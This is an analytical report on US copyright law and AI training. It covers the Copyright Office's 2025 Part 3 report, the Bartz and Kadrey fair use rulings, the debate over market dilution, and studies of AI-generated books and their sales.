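# Shira Perlmutter's 2025 report on AI training: the responses to it and the Bartz and Kadrey fair use rulings

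## The report, the two lawsuits and the fair use test

In May 2025 the US Copyright Office set out its view on whether AI companies may train their models on copyrighted works without permission or payment. The Office administers copyright law and advises Congress on it. Its director, the Register of Copyrights, was then Shira Perlmutter. Her report, Part 3 of a series on copyright and AI, dealt with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, music or video after training on very large collections of existing works. About six weeks later, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on much the same question in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both companies had trained language models on books and had downloaded books from shadow libraries, which are online collections that offer books free whether or not they are under copyright.

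The Office and the judges all applied the fair use test but disagreed about parts of it. They disagreed most sharply about market dilution, the theory that AI systems can harm authors by filling the market with works of the same kind, even when no output copies a particular book.

### The fair use test

The owner of a copyright has the exclusive right to copy the work, and training a model involves a good deal of copying. Developers download works, assemble datasets from them and make further copies during training. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), Perlmutter's staff concluded that several of these steps would infringe copyright unless some defense excused them. The main defense is fair use. Judges invented it, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976 with four factors for courts to consider:

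1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
2. The nature of the copied work. Copying a novel is harder to excuse than copying a factual or functional text.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how substantial that portion was.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The defendant has to prove fair use. Courts weigh the factors together in light of copyright's purpose, so a defendant can lose on two of them and still win the case. The Office expected the first and fourth factors to matter most in disputes over AI training.

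Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character rather than simply taking the original's place. Google's book search is a standard example. Google scanned whole books without permission to build a searchable database, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York called the purpose highly transformative, because a search gives people information about a book and does not replace reading it. The Supreme Court drew a limit in 2023, in a case about a screenprint of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol had changed the look of the photograph, but his foundation had licensed the print to a magazine, and a magazine could use either picture to illustrate a story about Prince, so the Court held that the first factor favored Goldsmith.

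Transformativeness is a matter of degree, and it strongly influences whether a court finds a use fair. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a count by the legal scholar Barton Beebe of fair use opinions from 1978 to 2005. All 13 appeals court opinions that found a use transformative also found it fair, as did 27 of the 29 from district courts. In 2018, however, TVEyes, a service that let clients search and watch recorded television, lost to Fox News even though the appeals court thought its use was "at least somewhat transformative."

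A court must also decide which use it is judging, since one company may copy the same book for several purposes. The Office thought that a model's initial training, its later fine-tuning and its retrieval of documents while answering a question could each need a separate analysis that considers the purpose of the finished product. Separating the uses became important in *Bartz*.

### How the Office made Part 3

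The U.S. Copyright Office began its AI project in early 2023 with public listening sessions and guidance on registering works that contain AI-generated material. In August 2023 it published a formal notice asking for comments. According to the Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), it received more than 10,000 comments from all 50 states and 67 countries, including some from authors, technology companies, libraries, sports leagues and a class of middle school students. Part 1 of the report, published in 2024, covered digital imitations of a person's voice or appearance. Part 2, published in January 2025, covered whether anyone can own the copyright in AI output, and Part 3 covered AI training.

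The comments were sharply divided on fair use. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, warned of "immeasurable harm" to creators from lost licensing income and a flood of low-quality substitutes. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that copyright liability would kill or cripple AI development and make the United States lose its lead. Meta argued that training identifies patterns of language across many works and takes no protected expression from any of them.

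The U.S. Copyright Office expected some AI training to qualify as fair use and some not to, and it gave neither side a general rule. It considered noncommercial research or analysis likely to be fair if the system's outputs do not reproduce portions of the works. It thought a developer was unlikely to have a defense if it copied expressive works from pirate sources, when it could reasonably have licensed them, to generate unrestricted content that competes with them in the marketplace. Many uses fall between these two, and whether they are fair depends on which works the developer copied, where it got them, why it copied them and what controls it placed on the outputs.

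The closing pages are somewhat harder on AI companies than this range suggests. The Office wrote there that using "vast troves" of copyrighted works commercially, to make expressive content that competes with them in existing markets, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries." That sentence mentions piracy only as an aggravating circumstance, introduced by "especially," and drops the condition that licenses be available. Read literally, it covers many commercial chatbots and music generators. The Office was cautious on policy, advising Congress to let the licensing market develop without government intervention for the time being.

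### The release and the dismissals

President Donald Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on May 8, 2025. Hayden had appointed Perlmutter in 2020 to head the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library. On May 9, the Office released Part 3 as a "pre-publication version," citing inquiries from Congress and interest from others. It promised a final version soon, with no substantive changes expected. On May 10, the White House told Perlmutter by email that her position was "terminated effective immediately" (AM 920 The Answer, *Supreme Court won't immediately let Trump administration fire copyright office head*).

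Representative Joe Morelle of New York, the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the Library, called the timing "surely no coincidence" in a statement that same day. He said Trump had acted less than a day after Perlmutter refused to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's efforts to mine copyrighted works for AI training. Perlmutter has also alleged in court that Trump removed her because he disagreed with the advice she gave Congress.

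The public evidence for this is circumstantial and mostly a matter of timing. The line quoted from the email gives no reason. Perlmutter may instead have lost her post as part of a wider change of leadership at the Library, since Hayden was dismissed before the report came out and after conservative complaints about a "woke" agenda there. Both explanations could be true. Judges have given the allegation some weight without making a finding on it. When a federal appeals court restored Perlmutter to office, it listed the alleged motive among the features that made her case extraordinary, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Perlmutter v. Blanche*.

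Her lawsuit, filed on May 22, 2025, is mainly about who has the power to dismiss a Register. The Librarian appoints the Register, and the President appoints the Librarian with the Senate's consent. Perlmutter argues that only a Senate-confirmed Librarian could remove her, and that Trump had no authority to make Todd Blanche, then deputy attorney general, the acting Librarian. According to Bloomberg Government's *Fired Copyright Chief Temporarily Regains Job During Appeal*, the administration relies on the Constitution and the Federal Vacancies Reform Act, which covers temporary appointments to vacant posts. In the Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025), the government called her an executive officer and accused the courts of interfering with the President's power to remove such officers.

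Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal district court in Washington refused three times in the summer of 2025 to protect her position while the case went on. He did not think a temporary loss of office was an irreparable harm. On September 10 the D.C. Circuit appeals court disagreed, two to one, and ordered the government to let her serve. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, compared her to a labor board member whose removal the Supreme Court had already temporarily allowed, according to Roll Call's *Appeals court halts firing of Copyright Office head Shira Perlmutter* (2025). The government then asked the Supreme Court to step in. In November, over Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent, the justices deferred the request until they had decided two other removal cases, SCOTUSblog reported. They denied it on June 30, 2026. *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (Mount, 2026) quotes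 the order's statement that the denial is not a ruling on the merits, so the main question remains open.

No decision on the merits of the case had been reported by early December 2026. Both sides have asked Kelly for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, and in July they filed further briefs on the Supreme Court's two removal decisions. The appeal is also pending, and its briefing schedule ran to October 30. Around the start of October, the administration again urged the appeals court to let it remove Perlmutter, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

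The final version of Part 3 has apparently not appeared either. In July 2026 the law firm Lowenstein Sandler still treated it as forthcoming in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026), and there has been no sign of it since.

### What the report can and cannot do

Part 3 does not bind courts, and neither would a final version. The Office acknowledged that weighing the factors is for judges, and it took no position on any pending case. Judges may still follow its reasoning where they find it convincing. In *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), the Supreme Court tied the weight of an agency's non-binding views to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent they are. By that measure, Part 3's strengths are that it draws on a long public record and comes from an office that regularly works on fair use. It is weaker where precedent is lacking, and Lowenstein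 Sandler points out that no controlling decision has clearly adopted market dilution.

In a June 2026 post collected on Techdirt's *copyright office* page, Joe Mullin argued that the Copyright Office has not been neutral in copyright policy debates. He was opposing H.R. 6028, which the House had just passed by voice vote. The bill would end the Library of Congress's supervision of the Office and have the President appoint the Register, with Senate confirmation, so future reports like Part 3 would come from a presidential appointee.

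The White House's view is much closer to the AI companies'. At the launch of the administration's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, Trump said that no one could run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book it used. He compared training to a person reading a book and learning from it, an analogy the Office had called faulty two months before. The written plan did not address copyright, so his remarks expressed an attitude more than a legal position. Neither a president's speech nor the Register's report binds courts.

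### The two lawsuits

Both cases came before judges of the federal district court for Northern California, whose rulings do not bind other judges. Each judge ruled on the evidence the parties in his case presented.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024 over the training of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from shadow libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It kept the files in a central library and chose from them for training. The writers did not claim that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work. On June 23, 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled separately on training and on the library, a division that EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings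 to Case Records* also describes. Anthropic won summary judgment on training and on scanning the books it had bought. Alsup did not excuse the pirated copies in its library as fair use, and that part of the case was headed for trial when Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion.

*Kadrey v. Meta* began in July 2023. By the time of the ruling, the thirteen plaintiffs included the fantasy novelist Richard Kadrey, the comedian Sarah Silverman, the novelist Junot Díaz and the playwright David Henry Hwang. They objected to Meta training its Llama models on copies of their books that it had downloaded from shadow libraries. Both sides asked for summary judgment on fair use, and on June 25, 2025, two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim. He left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed the books to other people while downloading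 them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users commonly upload as they download. The case was not a class action, so the ruling settled the rights of only these thirteen authors. Chhabria added that it did not establish that Meta's training was lawful, only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had not supported the right one with evidence.

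## The market dilution theory and the arguments for and against it

In Part 3, the U.S. Copyright Office treated lost sales, market dilution and lost licensing as separate kinds of harm under the fourth fair use factor, and a single novelist could suffer all of them. If a chatbot reproduces her chapters for people who would otherwise have bought the book, she loses sales through direct substitution. If the developer would have paid for permission to train on the book but used it without paying, she loses a licensing fee, even if nobody reads the model's output. Market dilution happens when readers buy AI-written novels of the same kind as hers. Those novels need not contain any of her sentences, characters or plots, so she may have no claim that they infringe her copyright.

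### The Office's argument

The Office read the word "effect" in the statute's fourth factor as covering any effect on the potential market, whether or not the competing work is similar enough to infringe. It wrote that AI systems produce material so quickly and in such volume that they "pose a serious risk of diluting markets" for the kinds of works they trained on. If thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones in the training data, and readers will have more trouble finding them.

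Musicians could lose royalties too. Streaming services commonly pay rights holders from a shared pool according to their share of plays, so each play of an AI-generated track leaves less for everyone else. Universal Music Group complained to the Office of "cheap content oversupply." The Office also cited a man whom federal prosecutors had charged with fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs to collect more than $10 million in royalties. That case is weak support for the theory, because the alleged scheme relied on fraudulent plays and did not require any listener to prefer AI music.

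The Office also applied its argument to style. Copyright does not protect a writer's or painter's style on its own, but the Office thought that imitations could still damage a creator's market when training on the creator's works had made them possible. The Writers Guild of America had warned that its members would have to compete with scripts from systems trained on their own writing. The Office also cited the wave of AI images in early 2025 that imitated the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. It thought these images could undermine the studio's licensing.

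The Office admitted that dilution was "uncharted territory," and its discussion cites no decision in which a court had counted losses from it. The statute's word "effect" does not settle whether sales lost to a non-infringing rival should count, because courts already disregard some real effects on a market. For example, a harsh parody may destroy demand for a song, but the Supreme Court does not count that loss because the parody does not take the song's place.

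### Competition and protected expression

AI companies opposed the theory before the Office adopted it. In its 2023 comments, Meta accepted that generative AI might "at least in theory" create works that compete with the originals in the overall market, but it denied that the fourth factor covers this kind of substitution. Anthropic told the Office that the key question was whether a use replaces the original, and that a more competitive marketplace was not in itself a harm. The AI company Scenario warned that a broader test could effectively ban the technology. The Copyright Alliance, by contrast, argued that generative AI often harms a creator's whole body of work, or the market more broadly, and that courts should consider this harm because it weakens the incentive to create. The Association of American Publishers said that a model whose outputs compete with a copied work clearly reduces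 that work's value.

The critics made much the same arguments after the report came out. *The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, by the digital rights group Public Knowledge, calls dilution a "fringe" theory and argues that copyright gives authors control over some uses of their own works but does not protect them from competition. It quotes the law professor Edward Lee, who says the theory would turn copyright into "a general monopoly against competition posed by noninfringing works." The *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026), filed in April in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic, also objects to dilution. The three technology trade groups repeated the argument in August in the *Mosaic* litigation in California. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in the same litigation by a civil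 liberties group and an industry group, describes copyright as designed to inhibit infringement, "not creative competition."

Chhabria (2025) had already answered in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that "indirect substitution is still substitution." If someone buys a romance novel written by a language model instead of one written by a person, the human author loses a sale. Chhabria thought that copyright law is meant above all to preserve people's incentive to create, and that a lost sale weakens that incentive whether or not the rival book copies a line. He expected plaintiffs to win many such cases by arguing dilution, although the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* had offered no meaningful evidence of it.

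The critics are right that any novelist may take readers from another by writing in the same genre. But Chhabria was asking whether the developer's own copying, which infringes unless it is fair use, should still be excused when it makes so much competition possible, not whether AI-written romances infringe. A court could rule against the developer and still leave everyone free to write romance novels. The critics therefore also need to show that the law should ignore this competition even when unauthorized copying helped to produce it, and for that they rely largely on precedent.

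### Precedent and *Sega v. Accolade*

Authors Alliance, a group that favors broad fair use, told the Office in 2023 that it could think of no fair use case that took such a broad approach to market harm. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, argued in a 2024 article that a model's outputs count as market harm only if they infringe. The law professors who supported Meta in *Kadrey* agreed. Chhabria cited Sag's article for the term "indirect" substitution but rejected its conclusion.

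Chhabria did not deny that the theory was new. He explained that most fair use cases involve one original and one later work, which is unlikely to take many sales from the original unless it is close to a copy. Earlier digital tools such as Google's book search could at most give people access to the originals, while a language model can generate "literally millions of secondary works." He accused Meta of "robotically applying concepts from previous cases" without considering that difference.

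*Sega v. Accolade* (1992) was harder to set aside, because it comes from the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose decisions bind federal judges in California. A video game company had copied Sega's code to learn how to make games for Sega's console. The court thought the copying was probably fair use, even though the new games would compete with Sega's. Meta quoted the case to the Office in 2023 to argue that the fourth factor does not penalize copying that merely lets someone enter the market for works of the same type. The law firm Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs is fair use* also relies on the case, describing Alsup's rejection of dilution in *Bartz* as consistent with *Sega*.

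Chhabria replied that the company in *Sega* had needed only the functional elements of the code, so its games gained nothing from Sega's creative expression. Language models do gain from such expression, he reasoned, because they learn to write better from word choice, word order and syntax, which are how authors express their ideas. His reply depends on a disputed account of what training takes from a book. In a September motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2026) maintained that it had used "non-expressive aspects" of published works. *Sega* is a strong precedent for the AI companies if OpenAI is correct, but it gives them little help with dilution if Chhabria is.

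### Schoolchildren and Joan Didion

Alsup rejected the theory by comparing AI training to using books to teach schoolchildren to write well, which he said could also "result in an explosion of competing works." He wrote that this was not the kind of displacement "that concerns the Copyright Act." Two days later Chhabria called the analogy "inapt" and no reason for "blowing off the most important factor in the fair use analysis." He reasoned that one person with a language model can generate countless competing works with a tiny fraction of the time and creativity it would otherwise take, and that teaching children to write has no comparable effect. The Office had rejected the broader comparison with human learning partly for the same reason, quoting the law professor Robert Brauneis's argument that training "transcends the human limitations" behind copyright's exclusive rights.

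The argument from scale only partly answers Alsup's objection, which was to the kind of loss. If the law ignores a kind of loss, it does not count, however large it is. But once a court accepts that indirect substitution counts, scale becomes very important, because courts consider under the fourth factor whether widespread conduct of the same sort would have a "substantially adverse impact" on the market.

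The federal government offered a sharper comparison in September 2026 in *In re OpenAI*, a group of suits in New York by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) notes that the young Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. By Chhabria's logic, it argues, Didion should have been liable to Hemingway every time she published a piece. Didion did make copies, so her case is closer to AI training than an ordinary writing lesson is. But the argument exaggerates Chhabria's position. He was judging the copies made for training and did not treat each later work as a new infringement. He also thought that someone creating one indirect substitute at a time could have only a limited effect on the market.

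### Training and output as separate uses

The U.S. Department of Justice put more weight on a different objection. It argued that courts must judge each use of a copyrighted work separately, and that training cannot replace anyone's book because it reveals nothing to the public. In its view, competition comes later, from outputs, which raise separate questions. The Department said Chhabria had "improperly collapsed" training and outputs, and that the Register of Copyrights had made the same mistake. It called her reasoning "threadbare" and mentioned her lawsuit over her removal.

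Sag agrees with the Department that dilution is not a relevant harm, but he considers its separation of training from output "a little bit too categorical." He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces stories with J.K. Rowling's protected characters, settings and plots. He writes that it would be artificial to say those stories reveal nothing about the copying that made them possible. His example weakens the argument that a court judging training must ignore outputs altogether, but it does not support the dilution theory, because the outputs he describes take protected expression.

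The Department also dismissed Chhabria's discussion as dicta, meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the decision and are not binding. *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), posted on Lee's website ChatGPT Is Eating the World on the day of the ruling, took the same view and described the theory as new. The label is fair, since Meta would have won whether or not Chhabria endorsed dilution. In Senate testimony that July, however, Lee (2025) relied on another part of the opinion, Chhabria's account of the purpose of Meta's copying. The Department also complained that Chhabria adopted the dilution theory "without the benefit of briefing," which is only partly right. The plaintiffs had barely raised it, but Meta and the professors on its side had argued against the theory, and Chhabria answered them.

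### Romance novels, biographies and cameras

The factual case for the theory is easiest to make with romance novels, which the Office and Chhabria both used as an example. Both assumed that many readers want another book of a familiar kind and care less about who wrote it. The theory's opponents can accept this and still object on legal grounds, so more sales data would not settle the disagreement. Lee, in a 2026 article that the Department of Justice quotes, argues that a genre is an idea nobody can own, so an author whose readers move to other books in the genre has lost nothing that copyright protects.

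Chhabria's other main example was biography. He doubted that AI would hurt Robert Caro's *Master of the Senate*, which many people specifically want to read, but he was confident that it would affect lesser-known biographies of Lyndon Johnson. This is commercially plausible but legally awkward, because someone who picks up an obscure biography may mainly want the facts of Johnson's life, which anyone may reuse. Chhabria noted elsewhere in the opinion that copyright still protects an author's way of expressing facts. Even so, the books most exposed to dilution are often those that appeal to readers for their facts or genre conventions, which copyright does not protect. He wrote that AI-generated books probably would not much reduce the sales of famous authors such as Agatha Christie, but could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from getting noticed.

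Public Knowledge applied the theory to older technology. Digital cameras let amateurs take professional-looking photographs and license them to news organizations, and Apple's GarageBand lets people record and release music from home. Both added large numbers of competing works, and on the group's reading of the theory both would count as market dilution. But neither example involves fair use. A camera does not need copies of other people's photographs to work, so a photographer who loses business to amateurs has no infringement claim. The examples show that copyright has never protected creators from cheaper tools in general, but they don't settle how to treat a tool whose maker copied the works it now competes with.

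### Whether the report influenced Chhabria

The *Kadrey* plaintiffs filed the report with the court on May 12, 2025, three days after its release and before Chhabria ruled. The *Plaintiffs' Statement of Supplemental Authority* (2025) attaches the whole report and cites a Ninth Circuit decision for the principle that the Office's views deserve at least the weight allowed by *Skidmore v. Swift*, but does not itself mention dilution.

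Judge Chhabria was interested in market dilution before the report came out. At the summary judgment hearing on May 1, he repeatedly asked whether AI content could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). His opinion cites the hearing transcript for Meta's argument that dilution does not count, but it never cites the report. The report may have made him more confident, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The report and the opinion both use romance novels as an example, but this is weak evidence of influence because the example is an obvious one.

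### The briefs in *In re OpenAI*

By the autumn of 2026 the argument had moved to New York, where Judge Sidney Stein was considering whether to decide fair use in *In re OpenAI* without a trial. On November 6 he approved 56 amicus briefs, which come from people and groups outside the case (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither. According to a breakdown by Chamber of Progress, which supports the defendants, at least 44 of the briefs address dilution, and only licensing drew more comment.

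The Authors Guild is one of the plaintiffs now pressing the theory, which OpenAI calls "not legally cognizable" in its motion. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told Stein that market harm from AI training does count and that the defendants were wrong to rely on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The publishers' association warned of a flood of AI-generated books built on its members' own works. Entertainment unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who had predicted that, as the company's models improved, genre fiction authors would worry more "about us substituting for them on Amazon." The remark suggests that someone at the company expected such competition, but it has no bearing on whether the law should count it.

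The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that if readers buy non-infringing AI-assisted romances instead of novels by Julia Quinn, who wrote *Bridgerton*, she "has no right under copyright law to prevent these competing books" from reaching the market. Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition" and warned Stein that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." A court that counts indirect substitution against AI developers would have to explain why it should not also count against a search engine or a future research tool. Chhabria's emphasis on scale is one possible limit, but he did not say how much competing output is enough.

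Legal scholars are divided on the case as a whole. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) lists law professors among the authors' supporters, but they could oppose fair use on other grounds, such as piracy or lost licensing, without accepting dilution. Sag, a leading critic of the theory, supported neither party in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026). He called individual rights "a poor fit" for speculative collective harms but allowed that "indirect expressive substitution", which falls short of direct copying, may count in appropriate circumstances.

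Stein's decision will be the first on AI training in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims, as Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. Chhabria thought news was especially vulnerable to indirect competition, because readers mostly want a clear and accurate account of events and may not care whether a person wrote it. But copyright does not protect the events themselves, so the publishers face the same difficulty as Johnson's lesser-known biographers.

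## What evidence would show market dilution

### Why Meta won

Chhabria expected authors to win many AI cases by arguing dilution, yet he ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors in *Kadrey* had barely argued it. The only harms their complaint listed were that Llama could reproduce text from their books and that Meta's copying had damaged the market for training licenses. Chhabria rejected the first on the facts, because neither side's expert reported getting more than 50 words of any of the books out of Llama, and the second as a matter of law. The authors also left dilution out of their own motion for summary judgment. They raised it only in their answer to Meta's motion, with a passing reference to an expert's brief discussion of articles about AI-generated books "flooding Amazon."

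Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, or of other books in the training data, at least in the short term. This was a weak test of dilution, because people need time to write and publish enough books with a new model to affect anyone's sales. Chhabria acknowledged that Meta had not ruled out future harm, but the authors had no data of their own, only what he called "speculation." He ruled on that record while admitting that the result "may be in significant tension with reality."

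Because Judge Chhabria considered Meta's use highly transformative, the authors had to win the fourth factor decisively to win the case. But he wrote that "any evidence that a jury could use to find in their favor" on dilution would have been enough to get to a jury.

### The judge's four questions

Chhabria set out what the expert's discussion had left open:

1. Can Llama write such books, or will it be able to soon? A developer can configure a model so that it won't produce book-length text, so a book written with some other model says little about Llama.
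2. Do the AI-written books compete with these plaintiffs' books? His examples were Sarah Silverman's memoir, Matthew Klam's short stories and Rachel Louise Snyder's nonfiction book on domestic violence.
3. How many sales do the plaintiffs' books lose to this competition, and will the losses grow as models improve?
4. How much of the threat comes from the copying? This means comparing the market when developers can copy the books with the market when they can't.

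The fourth question is the hardest because the answer changes what counts as a loss. Chhabria's baseline was a world in which language models exist but none have been trained on copyrighted books.

In an invented example, a novel would sell 1,000 copies if there were no language models. It would sell 900 if the only models were trained without copyrighted books, since even those could write some competing novels. With models trained on copyrighted books, it sells 850. The author loses 150 sales to AI, but only 50 of them count, because the other 100 would have been lost even if no copyrighted books had been copied.

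Chhabria expected a real difference. The record contained plenty of evidence that training on books makes models more creative and better at long texts, and he presumed that a model limited to public domain books would do worse. But nobody had tried to measure the difference, and its size depends on which alternative model a court uses for comparison. Removing one novelist's books from the training data would hardly change a model, so the comparison has to remove everyone's. Chhabria also predicted that developers would buy licenses if courts required them to. A licensed model would presumably write about as well as an unlicensed one, so the novel in the example might sell 850 copies anyway. Its author's loss would be the license fee, which Chhabria refused to count.

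### Burden of proof and *Hachette v. Internet Archive*

Fair use is a defense, so Meta had to present evidence that its copying did not threaten substantial harm to the market for the books. Meta did so, and Chhabria weighed the fourth factor in its favor because the authors offered no empirical evidence in reply. In practice, the authors needed data even though the formal burden stayed with Meta.

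They argued that the judge could infer harm without empirical evidence, as the Second Circuit had done in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024). The Internet Archive had let people download identical copies of publishers' books for free. The publishers had no empirical data showing lost sales, and the Archive's experts testified that no sales had been lost. The court still thought it "self-evident" that the practice would harm the market if it became widespread.

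Chhabria replied that *Hachette* required a single inference, that some readers would take a free copy instead of paying for one, while ruling against Meta would have required five. He would have had to infer that people could write competing books with Llama and that they would do so. He would also have had to infer that readers would buy those books instead of human-written ones, and instead of these plaintiffs' books in particular. The fifth inference was that training on copyrighted material made Llama meaningfully better at writing such books. He also cited the Supreme Court's 1994 parody decision, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, under which courts may not presume market harm when a use goes beyond "mere duplication for commercial purposes."

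Part 3, which the plaintiffs had filed with the court, would not have closed these gaps. Its passage on dilution relied on public comments, Universal Music Group's complaint about oversupply and an indictment for streaming fraud, and it cited no sales data. That may be enough for a policy report warning of a risk, but the passage did not address Llama or sales of any plaintiff's book.

### Studies of AI-written books and their sales

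*AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) has since provided much better evidence. Monthly releases of new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel also ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books through Pangram Labs' AI detector, which found AI text in almost none of the books released before 2023 and in more than half of those from 2025.

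Most of the AI books attracted very few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for these books, so they relied mainly on the number of customer ratings, which tracks sales closely. AI books received about 61% fewer ratings than other books released in the same category and month. On their own, a threefold rise in releases and reports of books "flooding Amazon" are therefore poor evidence of lost sales.

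Some of their results count against dilution. The number of human-written books held steady, and so did readers' use of them. Book output rose after 2023 among authors who were publishing before language models arrived, but an author can publish more and still earn less, so this does not settle the third question. Reimers and Waldfogel also estimate that AI books increased consumer surplus, the value readers get beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. Courts may weigh public benefits under the fourth factor, so an AI company could cite that figure in its defense.

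*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses sales records supplied by one of the five largest publishers. It covers 14,419 genre-fiction e-books, nearly all self-published, that were released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers ran the full texts through Pangram's detector and classed a book as having substantial AI text if more than 25% of its passages were flagged. Books with substantial AI text made up 20% of the sample but only 12.1% of sales around their release. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful one brought in $643,000.

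The strongest evidence for dilution in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is that average revenue fell in seven of eight genres among books with no detected AI text. The study compared books released in 2023 and in 2025, counting each book's revenue from pre-orders through its first 90 days on sale. Weak AI titles can't have lowered this average, because it excludes them.

Two of the other results are less persuasive than they look. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of sampled books with sales rose about 19-fold, while their quarterly revenue rose only about ninefold. But the sample excludes books published before 2023, so it began with one quarter's releases and would have grown quickly even without AI. In the genres where AI books were rarest, books without AI text held about 88% of the top 25 places, compared with about 63% in the genres where AI books were most common.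 Some of that difference is expected, because a genre with more AI books will tend to have more of them on any list.

The researchers call their comparisons "associational," and the fall in revenue could have other causes. They doubt that the whole market was slumping, because revenue per book without AI text rose 35% in fantasy, supernatural and horror, the group of genres where AI text appeared latest and was least common. But one group of genres is weak evidence against other explanations, such as changing tastes. Still, the study gives plaintiffs sales data consistent with dilution, which the *Kadrey* authors lacked.

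Neither study identifies which models people used to write the books. Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors in which 45% used AI in their work, and 85% of those used ChatGPT. The first question is therefore easier to answer in a case against OpenAI than in one against Meta.

The studies also provide little evidence on the fourth question. In the invented example, they are designed to measure the 150 lost sales and cannot separate out the 50. Chakrabarty and colleagues come closest with a test of rare phrases, which appear in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45.0% of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, compared with 37.7% in the top 50 without any. This suggests that successful AI novels draw heavily on the language of existing books, but the test cannot trace a phrase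 to a particular title. To answer the fourth question, researchers would need to compare books from two similar models, only one of which was trained on copyrighted books.

### Readers' preferences and music streams

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares readers' preferences for AI-generated and human writing. The paper relates its findings to all four of Chhabria's questions and adds that AI text is far cheaper to produce than the work of paid authors. The preference reported in its title makes substitution more plausible, because readers who prefer AI text in a study might also buy it. But in a shop, the author's name, the price and the marketing also affect what readers choose. The paper is therefore better evidence of whether AI writing can compete than of how many sales anyone has lost.

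*AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026), from the streaming service Deezer, reports that fully AI-generated tracks exceed half of its uploads on peak days but make up only 1–3% of streams. Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so their share could be higher on a service that promotes them. But up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, so even the small share may exaggerate how much people listen to them. The figures confirm the Office's prediction about volume, but they are little evidence that listeners are abandoning human musicians, and they don't show what any musician has lost.

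### Rulings since June 2025

In its motion of September 4, 2026, OpenAI discussed only two AI rulings on dilution, *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. In *Bartz*, Judge Alsup rejected the theory on legal grounds, so he needed no sales evidence. In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria accepted the theory but found the evidence missing. Neither judge had to choose between competing sales data.

*Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, March 2026) described the music publishers' case against Anthropic, which had a hearing set for July 15, as the most likely to bring a fair use ruling that year. Neither OpenAI nor the authors suing it cited a ruling from that case in their September briefs. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), Judge Stein had not ruled in *In re OpenAI* by November 2, and the last briefs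 were due on November 6.

### The sales evidence in *In re OpenAI*

Stein has more evidence before him than Chhabria did, at least in the book authors' cases. (OpenAI addresses the news publishers' suits in a separate motion, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).) OpenAI relies on an economist, Gregory Leonard, who found no systematic decline in sales of the authors' books after its products came out, and no statistically significant effect on prices. He also compared sales trends for more than 100 of the books with those of a control group that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no significant difference.

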